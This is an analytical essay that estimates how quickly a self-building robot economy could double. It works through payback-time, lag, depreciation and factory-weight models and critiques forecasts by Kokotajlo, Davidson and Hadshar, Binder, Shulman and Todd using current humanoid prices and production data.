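# How fast could robots double? Arguments from payback time, energy payback and living organisms

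## What a robot doubling time is and how it follows from a payback time

A robot doubling time is the time it takes for the working stock of robots and other machines that do physical work to double. The idea appears in forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). At present, people build the robots, mine the ore, make the steel and put up the factories, so the supply of workers limits how many machines an economy can make and use. Robots that could do all of those jobs would remove that limit. Each new robot would help build more robots, so the stock would grow like money at compound interest. Published estimates of the doubling time range from hours to a few years.

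*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how AI might develop over a few years, argues that a robot economy run by superintelligent AI might copy itself in under a year, because the cars that a modern plant turns out each year weigh at least as much as the plant itself. It infers a doubling time of a few weeks from plants and insects, and half a day from algae. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a note from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the first doublings would take about a year and later ones days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough, and a passage in its appendix gives "a few years" for the first doublings. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Damon Binder, 2026) uses official statistics on what American industries buy from one another. Binder finds that a fully automated economy using present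 production methods would double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included.

The sources differ slightly in what they treat as doubling. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a whole robot economy, including mines and factories. Davidson and Hadshar count robots and other "physical actuators", and Binder measures physical output. These doubling times are the same if every part of a machine economy grows at the same rate, but they differ if one part grows faster than the rest, for instance when robots multiply faster than the power stations that supply them.

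It helps to convert doubling times into growth rates. Let r be the continuous yearly rate at which a stock grows, so that after t years the stock has multiplied by e^(rt). The stock has doubled when e^(rt) = 2, and the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so the doubling time is 0.693 divided by r. The human economy, which by Kokotajlo and colleagues' reckoning doubles every twenty years or so, grows at r = 0.035. A doubling every year needs r = 0.69, and a doubling every three weeks needs r = 12. (A rate of 0.69 means growth of 100 percent from one year to the next, since machines added in January contribute to the growth in December.)

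### Yearly production, working stock and robots that build robots

A claim that robots have "doubled" can refer to the number made each year or the number at work, which can grow at different rates. If a factory makes 100 robots a year and none wear out, there are 100 robots after one year, 200 after two and 400 after four. The number at work keeps doubling while annual production stays the same, but each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

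In China, for example, 2,027,000 industrial robots were working in factories in 2024, about twice the number three years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). Yet China installed only 7 percent more robots in 2024 than in 2023. At that rate, yearly installations would take about ten years to double. The stock doubled quickly because installations were already large compared with the number of robots in place.

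Growth is slower worldwide. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* reports that yearly installations doubled over ten years and that the stock reached 4,664,000 in 2024. The federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the stock a year later at 5 million, up 9 percent and more than double the number seven years before. At 9 percent a year, a stock doubles in eight years. Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, but the stock grew by only about 420,000, so something like 180,000 old robots must have dropped out of the count, around 4 percent of the total. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, a rate at which yearly production would again double in about ten years.

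Davidson and Hadshar put the most recent doubling of the world's robots at six years. Their source is the International Federation of Robotics' *Record of 4 Million Robots in Factories Worldwide* (2024), which counted 4,281,585 robots operating in factories in 2023. The count leaves out drones, robot vacuum cleaners and humanoids, as well as excavators and machine tools, which would also count as physical actuators under Davidson and Hadshar's definition. Six years is therefore a fair baseline for factory robots, but we can infer rather little from it about the wider stock.

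For newer kinds of robot the best figures concern production. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimated how many robots of five kinds the world made in 2025 and how fast yearly production had been doubling since 2022:

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
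| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months |

Denain and Rivière advise against relying on the humanoid figure, the one that suggests explosive growth. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers want today's humanoids for research or marketing, because the machines can do little useful work, so current demand is a poor guide to what would happen if they became useful. Denain and Rivière still give the trend some weight, because humanoids are growing faster than many products did at a similar stage, and because manufacturers have not yet invested much in automated production lines, which leaves room for cheaper and faster manufacture. If the trend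 continued to 2031, it would give about 75 million humanoids a year. They consider this projection much more speculative than the ones for drones or quadrupeds. They consider quadrupeds the more reliable case of fast growth, since customers buy them for inspection, security and surveillance.

Robotic arms are an example of a mature market. Manufacturers were already selling them in large numbers in the 1990s, and yearly production now takes about eight years to double. Growth can still pick up again, as it did in the 2010s when Chinese manufacturing expanded.

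To see how much a surge in demand could speed up robot production, Denain and Rivière looked at wars and other shocks in which demand for a complicated product jumped. American production of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War demand arrived and 2.8-fold a year afterwards, so its doubling time fell from about three years to eight months. Growth in American tank production reached 4.47-fold a year, a doubling in under six months. In the most comparable cases, the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. With the same acceleration, quadruped robots would double every 5 to 8 months and the mature kinds of robot every 10 to 16 months.

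Denain and Rivière then checked these rates against factory construction times and the supply of components. If the shock came at the end of 2027, they judge that producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Even the lower range implies that production doubles every eight or nine months from its 2025 level. These estimates assume human engineers, managers and factory workers. They mostly leave out robots building robots, which Denain and Rivière expect to matter only after many capable robots are at work.

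A doubling time of some months is not, by itself, evidence that machines have begun to copy themselves, since people have achieved similar doubling times with tanks. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) distinguishes "direct" growth, in which the number of new robots does not depend on how many exist, from "replicative" growth, in which existing robots help make new ones, and holds that androids need both. The two can look identical on a graph for years if people keep investing more in robot factories. But direct growth continues only as long as people keep adding workers, money and factories from outside the robot population. Replicative growth supplies its own workers, so forecasters expect it to continue after direct growth would have run out of them.

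A robot population can also have a short doubling time while it is still small. Davidson and Hadshar note that there will at first be far fewer robots than human workers, and that during this period the robot doubling time will not match how fast industry as a whole grows.

### One self-copying machine

The simplest model of replicative growth has one kind of machine, which makes more of itself. This machine represents an average portion of a larger collective, since nobody in this debate expects a single humanoid to build another on its own. Davidson and Hadshar describe the collective as an array of machines in a set of factories, which produce parts for machines that produce parts for other machines and can replicate only together.

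Its key property is the payback time P, the time the machine needs to earn or produce as much as it cost to make. The measure can be money, goods or energy. In each unit of time a machine produces a fraction 1/P of a new machine, and N machines produce N/P. If all of that output becomes new machines, and the new machines start work at once, then

dN/dt = N/P, and therefore r = 1/P.

The doubling time is 0.693 times the payback time. Davidson and Hadshar get a payback time of 5 months for a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year. At that payback time, the stock of robots grows at a rate of 0.2 a month, or 2.4 a year, and doubles in 3.5 months.

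Davidson and Hadshar treat the payback time as the doubling time, which would give 5 months instead of about 3.5. The difference depends on how soon the earnings are reinvested. If the owner of a single robot saves its earnings for five months and then buys a second one, the stock doubles in exactly five months, and doubling it again takes another five. But a fleet of 1,000 robots earns the price of a new one roughly every three and a half hours. If the owner buys each new robot as soon as the fleet has earned its price, and it starts earning straight away, this continuous compounding shortens the doubling time to 0.693 of the payback time. The continuous version describes a large stock better. Using the payback time instead makes the doubling time about 44 percent longer, but this error is small compared with the other uncertainties.

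A more serious problem is that a payback time can leave out much of what it takes to build a robot. A robot that earns its own price in five months has earned enough to buy another, but building that one takes a factory, machine tools, a steel works and a power station. The payback time has to cover all of these to determine how fast the whole stock grows. Binder's series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore measures payback by sector, as the time a sector's own equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, counting every input that reaches it indirectly through other industries. With P measured this way, 1/P is an upper limit on the growth rate, because everything the simple model omits can only slow growth. A payback time in money doesn't guarantee such a limit, because it depends on today's wages and robot prices, and both would change if robots became plentiful.

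Real growth would at first mix the two kinds that *When will androids outnumber humans?* separates. Suppose that human-run factories supply a fixed D new robots a year, and that the N robots already at work add N/P more, where P is the payback time in years. The robots add more than the human-run factories once N exceeds D × P, the number those factories deliver in one payback time. With a million robots a year from the factories and a payback time of five months, this happens at about 417,000 robots. Before that point, people set the rate of growth, and the payback time hardly affects it.

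### Wear, and the share that goes back into growth

Machines wear out. If a fraction d of the stock fails each year, the growth rate falls to

r = 1/P − d.

With a payback time of 5 months, losing a third of the stock every year lengthens the doubling time only from 3.5 months to 4.0. Losses matter far more when payback is slow. If robots take two years to pay for themselves, the stock doubles in 1.4 years if none fail, and in 4.2 years if a third fail annually.

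The doubling time also depends on when robots fail, and early breakdowns lengthen it most. Suppose every robot works for exactly three years and then stops. The average life is again three years, but at a five-month payback the doubling time stays very close to 3.5 months. In a stock that grows this fast, nearly all the robots are young, so only a tiny fraction reach the age of three at any moment.

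Owners may also want to do something with their robots besides making more of them. If a share s of output goes back into new machines,

r = s/P − d.

If half the output is reinvested and no robots wear out, a stock of robots with a five-month payback time doubles in 6.9 months, twice as long as with full reinvestment. If a third of the stock also fails each year, doubling takes 9.6 months, because some of the reinvested output has to replace worn-out robots. Binder gives a similar proportion for a whole economy, which would double every 20 months if it reinvested half its output, roughly twice the time it would take with full reinvestment.

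The share s can be larger than one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another Forethought work, points out that robots with such high returns would attract outside capital, so the stock could grow faster than its own earnings allow until the market was saturated. Growth from those earnings would then be a soft lower limit on the growth rate. If investors put in as much again as the robots earn, s is 2 and the formula gives the five-month robot a doubling time of under two months. This is right as far as finance goes, but outside money buys robots only as fast as somebody can build them, as the same work states. The payback formula has so far assumed that the speed of building is not a limit.

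### Lag

Between the day somebody commits steel and labour to a machine and the day the machine starts to produce, time passes. This delay is the lag, L. Machines that enter service today come from the output of the stock as it was L ago, when it was smaller:

dN/dt = N(t − L)/P.

For a stock that grows steadily at rate r, the stock L ago was smaller by a factor of e^(rL). Putting that in gives

r × e^(rL) = 1/P.

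Ordinary algebra can't isolate r. The exact solution is rL = W(L/P), where W is Lambert's W function, but trial and error works well enough. For P = 5 months and L = 6 months, r × e^(6r) has to equal 0.2 a month. Trying r = 0.1 gives 0.182, which is too low. Trying 0.106 gives 0.200, so the doubling time is 0.693/0.106, or 6.5 months.

The same calculation for other lags and for much faster paybacks gives these doubling times, with no wear and full reinvestment:

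| Payback time | No lag | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.5 months | 5.2 months | 6.5 months | 8.9 months |
| 6 weeks | 4 weeks | 10 weeks | 14 to 15 weeks | 22 weeks |
| 1 day | 17 hours | under 3 weeks | under 5 weeks | 8 weeks |

The six-week payback is Binder's figure for a robot that costs $30,000 and replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock. The one-day payback is included only to show the limit, and nobody forecasts it. With no lag before new robots enter service, the six-week robot doubles 3.6 times as fast as the five-month robot, which is exactly the ratio of their payback times. With a six-month lag, it doubles only about twice as fast. With that lag, even robots that paid for themselves in a day would take more than a month to double.

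A stock of robots can double in less time than a new robot takes to arrive. A robot with a short payback time finances many successors once it is running, and in a steadily growing stock, earlier orders are always arriving. At the start there are no earlier orders, so someone who begins with a batch of robots and a six-month lag sees no growth for six months, then rapid growth. The formula gives the pace after the effect of this initial wait has faded. Denain and Rivière find the same wait in human-built production, which cannot rise much above its trend until the first new factories open.

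The lag depends on what is being built. Delivering and installing a single robot might take weeks, while building a factory takes much longer. The lag is shorter than the construction time because builders don't commit all the materials on the first day. If a factory takes six months to build, the first materials wait six months and the last ones hardly at all, so the average wait is about three months, as Binder notes in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. A lag of 6 months therefore corresponds roughly to factories that take a year to build, and a lag of 12 months to factories that take two. Denain and Rivière give construction times for new factories of 6 to 9 months at best in China and two years or more in most Western countries, which fall mostly within the table's range.

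Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses a toy economy with one sector and a construction lag to distinguish two regimes. When the lag is short compared with the doubling time, the growth rate stays close to 1/P, where P is the payback time, so a better machine speeds up growth almost in proportion. When the lag is at least as long as the doubling time, the lag mostly determines the growth rate. The payback time then enters only through a logarithm, so large improvements in the machine speed up growth only slightly.

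Davidson and Hadshar base their case for acceleration on the rule that if robots become twice as easy to make, the growth rate doubles. The rule is exact when there is no lag. With a six-month lag, cutting the payback time from 5 months to 2.5 raises the growth rate by 48 percent, and cutting it from 6 weeks to 3 raises it by 33 percent. For the growth rate to double, the lag has to halve along with the payback time. Cheaper robots do not guarantee a shorter lag, though the technology that makes them cheap might also make factories quicker to build.

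A small percentage cut in the payback time shortens the doubling time more than the same percentage cut in the lag, as long as the lag is less than e (about 2.7) times the payback time. Above that ratio, which corresponds to rL = 1, cutting the lag helps more. For a robot with a payback time of 5 months, the threshold is a lag of nearly 14 months, so if factories take a year to build, its makers should still work on the robot first. For a payback time of 6 weeks, the threshold is 16 weeks, so with the same factories they would gain more from faster construction.

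Wear and partial reinvestment fit into the same equation:

(r + d) × e^(rL) = s/P.

If half the output of the robot with the five-month payback goes into new robots, a third of the stock fails each year and the lag is six months, the doubling time is between 14 and 15 months. None of these assumptions is extreme, but together they make the doubling time about four times as long as the payback time alone would suggest.

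## How soon a robot earns its own cost

The simplest way to estimate a robot's payback time is to compare its price with the wages of the people it could replace. If an employer pays $40,000 a year for a job, a robot that does the job is worth about $40,000 a year. If the robot's price is only a few months of those wages, the savings could soon pay for another robot.

Davidson and Hadshar start from a scenario they call unrealistic, in which robots drop from the sky tomorrow. The robots can do every physical task as well as a person, they cost what robots cost today, and AI directs them as well as the most productive human workers. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, for three times as many hours, and is twice as productive per hour does $240,000 of work a year. Davidson and Hadshar found humanoids priced between $30,000 and $150,000 and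 assumed a price of $100,000, at which the robot pays for itself in 5 months.

Binder's robot costs $30,000 and replaces one worker at $30 an hour. Working around the clock, it earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. It would earn about $263,000 a year, only a tenth more than Davidson and Hadshar's robot, so nearly all of the gap between Binder's six weeks and their five months comes from the difference in the robots' prices. Binder uses the six-week figure only to show that machine labour would be cheap, not to estimate a doubling time.

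Both calculations resemble an earlier one by Carl Shulman, an independent researcher. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, Shulman compared a $50,000 robot with factory workers who earn $50,000 a year. A robot that matched the best of them and never stopped might produce a few hundred thousand dollars of value a year, which gives a payback time of "some months". In a later 80,000 Hours interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he considered industrial robots that cost $50,000 to $100,000 and could each replace several workers if the software were good enough. With better technology and management as well, he expected them to pay for themselves in well under a year.

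In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd estimates a robot's hourly cost. He expects the price of a humanoid to fall from $100,000 to $10,000 if production grows a thousandfold. Spread over three years of continuous work, $10,000 comes to $0.40 an hour. Maintenance roughly doubles that figure, and electricity adds three cents. Running the AI might cost up to $10 an hour at first, but Todd expects this to become negligible within six years, because algorithms get about three times as efficient each year. A robot would then cost less than a dollar an hour, 10 to 100 times less than a worker in a rich country.

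The simpler calculations leave out these running costs. With Todd's maintenance rate and AI at $10 an hour, the payback time rises from 6 weeks to between 9 and 10 weeks for Binder's robot, and from 5 months to about 10 months for Davidson and Hadshar's. If AI costs $1 an hour, the payback times are about 6.5 weeks and 6 months.

To turn these payback times into doubling times, we have to assume that a robot can do all the work a person does, that wages measure how much its work adds to robot production, that today's price covers the full cost of making one more robot, and that wages and prices hold steady as robots multiply.

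### What humanoid robots can do in late 2026

Humanoid robots are not yet close to earning $240,000 a year. At BMW's factory in South Carolina, a humanoid from the company Figure AI has been moving parts from containers into trolleys. The factory's head of logistics says that such robots are "still slower than humans" (Carscoops, *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*, 2026). Figure also tested its robots on chores such as folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. They finished the whole task in 56 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for a model that had not learned from Figure's data on human behaviour (Salvador, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 2026). An employer would still need a person to deal with the other 44 percent.

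Aitu, a Chinese sewing technology company, estimates that one of its humanoid robots could pay for itself in about 18 months at its current efficiency, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). The robots load fabric into sewing machines, and Aitu's chief executive puts their efficiency at 20 to 30 percent of a human worker's, according to 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some robots are already faster than people at a single task. Xinhua also reports that a robot on a car-parts line taps holes in seat-belt components in as little as 12.9 seconds, a job that took a worker about 18 seconds.

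A slow robot can have a short payback time if it is cheap. Working day and night at a quarter of a person's speed, a robot would do $30,000 worth of work a year, three-quarters of what an American worker does. At a price of $100,000 it would take more than three years to pay for itself, but at $13,000 it would take only about 5 months, the same as Davidson and Hadshar's far more capable robot. However, a robot that can only load fabric cannot build another robot. Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that humanoids can do individual processes well but cannot run a whole production flow without people. As long as that is true, the supply of human workers limits how fast robots can multiply, however quickly each robot pays for itself.

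The hardware is also unfinished. Tesla began making its Optimus humanoid on a production line in October 2026. But Elon Musk does not expect to deliver any to customers until late 2027, because of problems with the hands, durability and AI (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and the weakest supplier determines how many robots Tesla can make (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). The hands are the hardest part to engineer because they need custom gears and have to last.

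Binder argues that hardware is not what holds robots back. People have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines can do skilled physical work when something competent controls them. Robot hands are already better than the hooks some amputees use to farm and weld. These examples are a good reason to expect that better AI would make robots far more useful. They are weaker evidence of durability, because the payback calculations assume that a robot works day and night, 8,760 hours a year, while an operator may use a manipulator only occasionally.

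The assumption that robots would be twice as productive as the average worker is also doubtful. Davidson and Hadshar take it from a study in which workers one standard deviation above the median were worth twice as much as the median worker. But they also cite studies of mostly manual jobs in which the best workers produced only 1.6 to 1.9 times the average. If a robot is only as productive as the average worker, it takes 10 months to pay for itself, or two and a half years if it also works only a single shift.

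A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* doubts that humanoids are close to good enough to replace people, and thinks that going from a working prototype to 100 million or more robots would take another 10 to 20 years. Going from one robot to 100 million takes between 26 and 27 doublings, so even this timetable implies an average doubling time of 4.5 to 9 months, which is comparable to a payback time of months.

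### What a wage measures

How quickly a robot earns back its cost depends on local wages. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman puts the average income worldwide at around $10,000 a year. At that wage, the robot that pays for itself in 5 months in the United States would take 20 months, even though it would do the same work at the same speed and could help build just as many robots.

A robot can also be worth less than the wage of the worker it replaces, because a simpler machine may do the job for less. Carscoops reports that Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said humanoids in car factories can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". If a conveyor belt could do the worker's job, the robot saves its owner only the price of the belt.

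The biggest problem is that robots supply only labour, and making a robot also takes materials and machine time. Suppose half the cost of a $100,000 robot is labour and the other half is materials and machine time. In 5 months, the robot does $100,000 of work. This is enough labour for two new robots, but the owner has to sell some of it to buy the materials and machine time. That is easy while robots are rare, since employers all over the world would rather hire a robot than pay a wage. It gets harder once robots do most of the work, because everyone has labour to sell and wants machines and materials in return.

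On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman similarly distinguishes a robot's financial return from its physical return. He says the two would diverge, and he uses the financial return only as a starting point. To find the doubling time, he asks how long a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment would take to produce another set like it.

### Falling wages and rising part prices

If robots multiplied, competition between their owners would push down the price of their work. Todd's $10,000 robot, counting maintenance and electricity but not AI costs, pays for itself in two weeks if its owner can charge $30 an hour. If competition pushes the charge down to $1 an hour, that takes nearly two years. Todd's estimate that robots would cost much less than people is a good argument that demand would be huge, but the low cost also means the early profits would not last.

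Robots do not necessarily copy themselves more slowly when wages fall. A robot that earns $1 an hour does as much work as it did at $30. The labour needed to make a new robot also gets cheaper, so the robot's price should fall. The remaining cost is mostly machinery, materials and energy, and the payback time then depends on how quickly those can produce more of themselves.

The prices of parts and materials would probably rise at first. Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, making physical goods more expensive in the short run. If bidding for motors and gears doubled the price of a $100,000 robot, its payback time would double to 10 months. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's note goes further, arguing that automated factories would still need energy and raw materials, whose prices would soar as soon as the factories needed them in bulk.

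High prices would slow down anyone who had to buy robots out of earnings, but they would also encourage suppliers to produce more. Binder expects idle factories to start up, underused ones to produce more, and more people to take factory jobs while the boom lasts. How much this helps depends on how quickly each supplier can expand, which a calculation based on wages cannot show.

### What robots cost now

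Robot prices have fallen a lot since Davidson and Hadshar chose $100,000. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports that Chinese companies made more than 97 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, so their prices matter most. People.cn's *Humanoide Roboter erobern den Massenmarkt* (2026) cites the prospectus of Unitree, one of the largest makers, whose average humanoid price fell from 593,000 yuan (about $87,000) in 2023 to 260,000 in 2024 and 167,000 (about $25,000) in the first three quarters of 2025. An industrial model from Astribot starts at 89,900 yuan (about $13,000). Leju Robotics' Kuavo humanoids cost more, averaging 308,100 yuan (about $45,000) in 2025.

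Prices have kept falling in 2026. Unitree cut the starting price of its R1 from 39,900 yuan to 29,900, or about $4,400, according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). In TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026), another maker, EngineAI, says that a general-purpose humanoid able to do practical tasks now costs less than 100,000 yuan, or about $15,000. AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and took in nearly $300 million in revenue, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Even if all that revenue came from humanoids, their average price was only about $31,000.

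Binder's $30,000 is therefore a realistic price for a humanoid today, but not for one that can replace a factory worker. A reader of Todd's piece objected that cars are a poor guide to such a robot's cost. Machines with many precise joints, such as surgical robots, can cost around $3 million, and workers still assemble them by hand. Humanoids have turned out far cheaper than that. But a low price is no evidence that a robot's hands would last through years of factory work, and Todd allows for this by doubling the long-run cost estimate in case fine motor control stays expensive.

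Robot prices are falling partly because, as shipments rise, companies can spread the cost of research and production lines over more units, according to Guo Tao, a Chinese industry researcher quoted by People.cn. This makes each robot cheaper as long as the production lines already exist. If robots multiply so fast that companies constantly have to build new lines, each robot becomes more expensive.

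### The cost of building factories

Davidson and Hadshar's main correction to the 5-month figure is to account for the cost of building new factories. The price of a robot includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the factory will make robots for years. But for the number of robots to double in a year, the number of factories has to double too. If companies normally spread a factory's cost over ten years, the factory cost per robot that year is ten times the usual amount.

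The effect on the payback time depends on how much of a robot's price goes to plant, meaning factories and their machinery. Let c be that share, with the cost of the plant spread over ten years, and let T be the payback time in years. If the robots have to pay for the plant in T years, the plant's share of the cost rises by a factor of 10/T, while the rest of the price, 1 − c, stays the same. Davidson and Hadshar's robot earns 2.4 times its original price each year, so

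2.4T = (1 − c) + 10c/T.

This gives a payback time of about 0.9 years if plant is a tenth of the price, 1.1 years if it is a fifth, and 2.0 years if it is all of it. For Binder's robot, which earns 8.76 times its price each year, 8.76 replaces 2.4:

| Plant's share of the price | $100,000 robot earning $240,000 a year | $30,000 robot earning $263,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 months | 6 weeks |
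| 10 percent | 10 months | 5 months |
| 20 percent | 13 months | 6 months |
| 50 percent | 19 months | 9 months |
| All | 24 months | 13 months |

If plant makes up only a tenth of the price, the payback time of the $100,000 robot doubles and that of the $30,000 robot more than triples. The cheaper robot pays for itself 3.6 times as fast as the other when plant costs nothing, but only 1.9 times as fast when plant makes up the whole price. This fits Binder's finding that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely affect the growth of an automated economy.

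Charging a factory's whole cost to the robots it makes in its first year or two still accounts for the robots it makes later. The same equation describes a stock of robots that grows steadily at a rate of 1/T, where the only factory cost is for the extra plant needed as production rises. Older factories keep running, and their output counts towards the growth. The doubling time is again 0.693 of the payback time. Leaving out wear, the $100,000 robots therefore double in about 7 months if plant is a tenth of the price and 17 months if plant is the whole price.

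The right value of c depends on how much of the supply chain we include. In 80,000 Hours, Shulman says that TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and plant worth about $100 billion. Spread over ten years, the plant would cost $10 billion a year, or 14 percent of revenue. That counts only TSMC's own plant, but in a growing robot economy the suppliers, steelworks and power stations have to multiply too. If machines did all the work, nearly every cost would ultimately be the cost of plant, and c would be close to 1.

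Davidson and Hadshar's own estimate corresponds to this extreme. They reason that robots could double in two years because they would produce six times as much value as in 5 months, while the plant would cost only five times as much. Two years is actually 4.8 times as long as 5 months, so the robots would just about break even. The result also depends on the assumption that companies normally spread the cost of plant over ten years. If they spread it over five, as Shulman suggests for some equipment, the payback time with c = 1 falls to 1.4 years.

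This correction applies only once robot makers need new factories. Davidson and Hadshar note that makers could take over existing factories first, and would need new ones only when those could not make enough robots. Todd estimates that converted car factories could make about a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years. While makers are using existing factories, robots could multiply faster than the table suggests, because the buildings and much of the machinery are already paid for.

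On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman also raises the cost of plant tenfold for a doubling time of one year, but he expects other savings to cancel this out. Mass production, better designs and not having to pay human wages might cut the cost of a $50,000 robot to $5,000, so a tenfold increase would only return it to $50,000. He concludes that robots could double in well under a year, and eventually in months. The cost reduction is plausible, but it takes time. Todd estimates that a tenfold fall in cost requires a thousandfold increase in yearly production, or about ten doublings. If existing factories could supply most of those doublings, costs might fall before new factories had to be paid for. Otherwise, the first few doublings would be slower than Shulman suggests.

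### Building in a hurry

Davidson and Hadshar's other correction is that building things quickly costs more. A new factory takes one to two years to build. They argue that doubling the number of robots in 5 months would mean building factories in weeks, about 50 times faster than now. They say this would be very expensive and might not be possible without better technology, but they don't estimate the extra cost.

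The 50-fold figure is probably too high, because under the lag formula, a stock of robots can double in less time than it takes to build a factory. But a stock of robots that pay for themselves in 5 months still could not double in 5 months without faster construction or higher earnings.

Davidson and Hadshar think that neither correction matters much at a doubling time of around two years, and they raise their estimate from 5 months to between one and two years. They then lower it because AI would replace the human thinking that goes into making a robot. If that thinking accounts for half the cost, they say, replacing it would halve the doubling time, to about a year or less. This overstates the reduction once the cost of new factories is included. In the equation above, halving every cost shortens the payback time by only about a third, because faster growth leaves the robots less time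 to pay for the plant.

The appendix then ends at "a few years", although the main text gives "on the order of a year", and it is hard to see why. The appendix gives two reasons why the real world might be faster than the paper's scenario: people would help to build the robots, and existing factories could switch to making them. It then cites doubling times of about two years for solar panels, smartphones and electric cars. The longer figure does not follow from the wage calculation, and the next part of the appendix starts again from about one year, so one year seems to be the paper's actual estimate.

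The summary table in the appendix also has the payback ratio upside down. It gives the doubling time as a worker's wage divided by the cost of a robot. With Davidson and Hadshar's numbers, that is 2.4, which is how many times a robot earns its own cost in a year. Dividing the cost by the yearly earnings gives the intended payback time of 0.42 years, or 5 months. The mistake does not affect their estimate, since they do the calculation correctly in the text. They also put less weight on wages than on their other method, which compares the yearly output of factories with the value of the factories.

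## How soon a factory makes its own weight, and what machines designed to copy themselves would need

A payback time based on wages depends on what people earn, so it is an indirect guide to how fast machines can make other machines. Two other arguments are based on factories. One compares the weight of a factory with the weight of what it makes in a year, and the other compares the value of its buildings and equipment with the value it adds in a year.

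### The car-factory estimate

Kokotajlo and colleagues base the weight argument on Tesla's Gigafactory Shanghai, which makes 750,000 cars a year. A car weighs about two tons, so a year's output weighs 1.5 million tons. They estimate the plant's weight from that of the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor, or 0.13 tons per square foot. The Shanghai plant has 4.5 million square feet, so at the same ratio it would weigh about 590,000 tons. They expect the true figure to be lower, because a skyscraper needs stronger supports than a low building, and conclude that the plant probably weighs well under a million tons.

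If the plant weighs 590,000 tons, it makes its own weight in cars in 4.7 months. If it weighs a million tons, it takes 8 months. Treated as payback times with no lag, these figures give doubling times of 3.3 and 5.5 months. Kokotajlo and colleagues give a more cautious figure of under a year, assuming that raw materials do not run out. They compare their task to asking the inventors of the steam engine how long a modern car factory takes to make its own weight in cars.

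The guess about the building's weight is crude, and the comparison with a skyscraper leaves out the presses, robots and conveyors inside the plant. But this isn't the main problem, because even if that equipment doubled the plant's weight, the plant would still make its own weight in cars in under ten months.

A bigger problem is that a car factory makes cars rather than more car factories. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a summer study held in 1980, mentions a common objection to self-copying machines, that an assembly line can make cars but no number of cars could build an assembly line. The mathematician John von Neumann had already shown that a machine in an idealised world of simple cells can build a complete copy of itself, so the objection does not prove that machines can't copy themselves. But it does apply to the Shanghai estimate, because in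 Kokotajlo and colleagues' own scenario, converted factories make robots, which then help to build new factories. The time needed to build a factory therefore matters as much as the time needed to make a car.

We can't tell from weight alone whether a ton of factory takes more or less work to make than a ton of car. Concrete and steel beams take much less work per ton than a car, but presses and welding robots may well take more, because they have to be precise and last for years.

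The estimate also counts the weight of parts and materials made elsewhere, such as steel, glass, chips and tyres, but not the weight of the factories that made them. As a result, the estimated time gets shorter when the plant does less of the work. If Tesla shut its press shop and bought finished body panels, the plant would weigh less and still turn out 1.5 million tons of cars a year. A shed where workers only fitted wheels to otherwise finished cars might turn out its own weight in cars in a few days.

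### Adding up the stages

In *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, Shubov (2021) calculates the same ratio for individual machines and calls it the "own mass production time". A 25-ton machine that makes thin steel pipe for 20 hours a day produces its own weight in two days. Machines that make nuts take 10 to 26 days, with lighter nuts taking longer. Metal normally passes through about five machines and robotic assemblers before it becomes a finished product, and Shubov estimates the total at 12 to 20 days.

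The time a production line takes to make its own weight is the sum of the times its successive stages take to process theirs. For example, a line that turns out one ton a day might need two tons of a machine that takes two days to process its own weight, and ten tons of a machine that takes ten days. The line weighs 12 tons, so it takes 12 days to make its own weight.

By the same reasoning, the Shanghai plant's 4.7 months covers only one stage, and the total must include the time for every supplier's plant. If the mines, steelworks, glassworks and parts factories that supply the Shanghai plant weigh four times as much as it does, the total rises to about two years. Mines and smelters can add a lot, because they handle several tons of rock for every ton of metal in the car.

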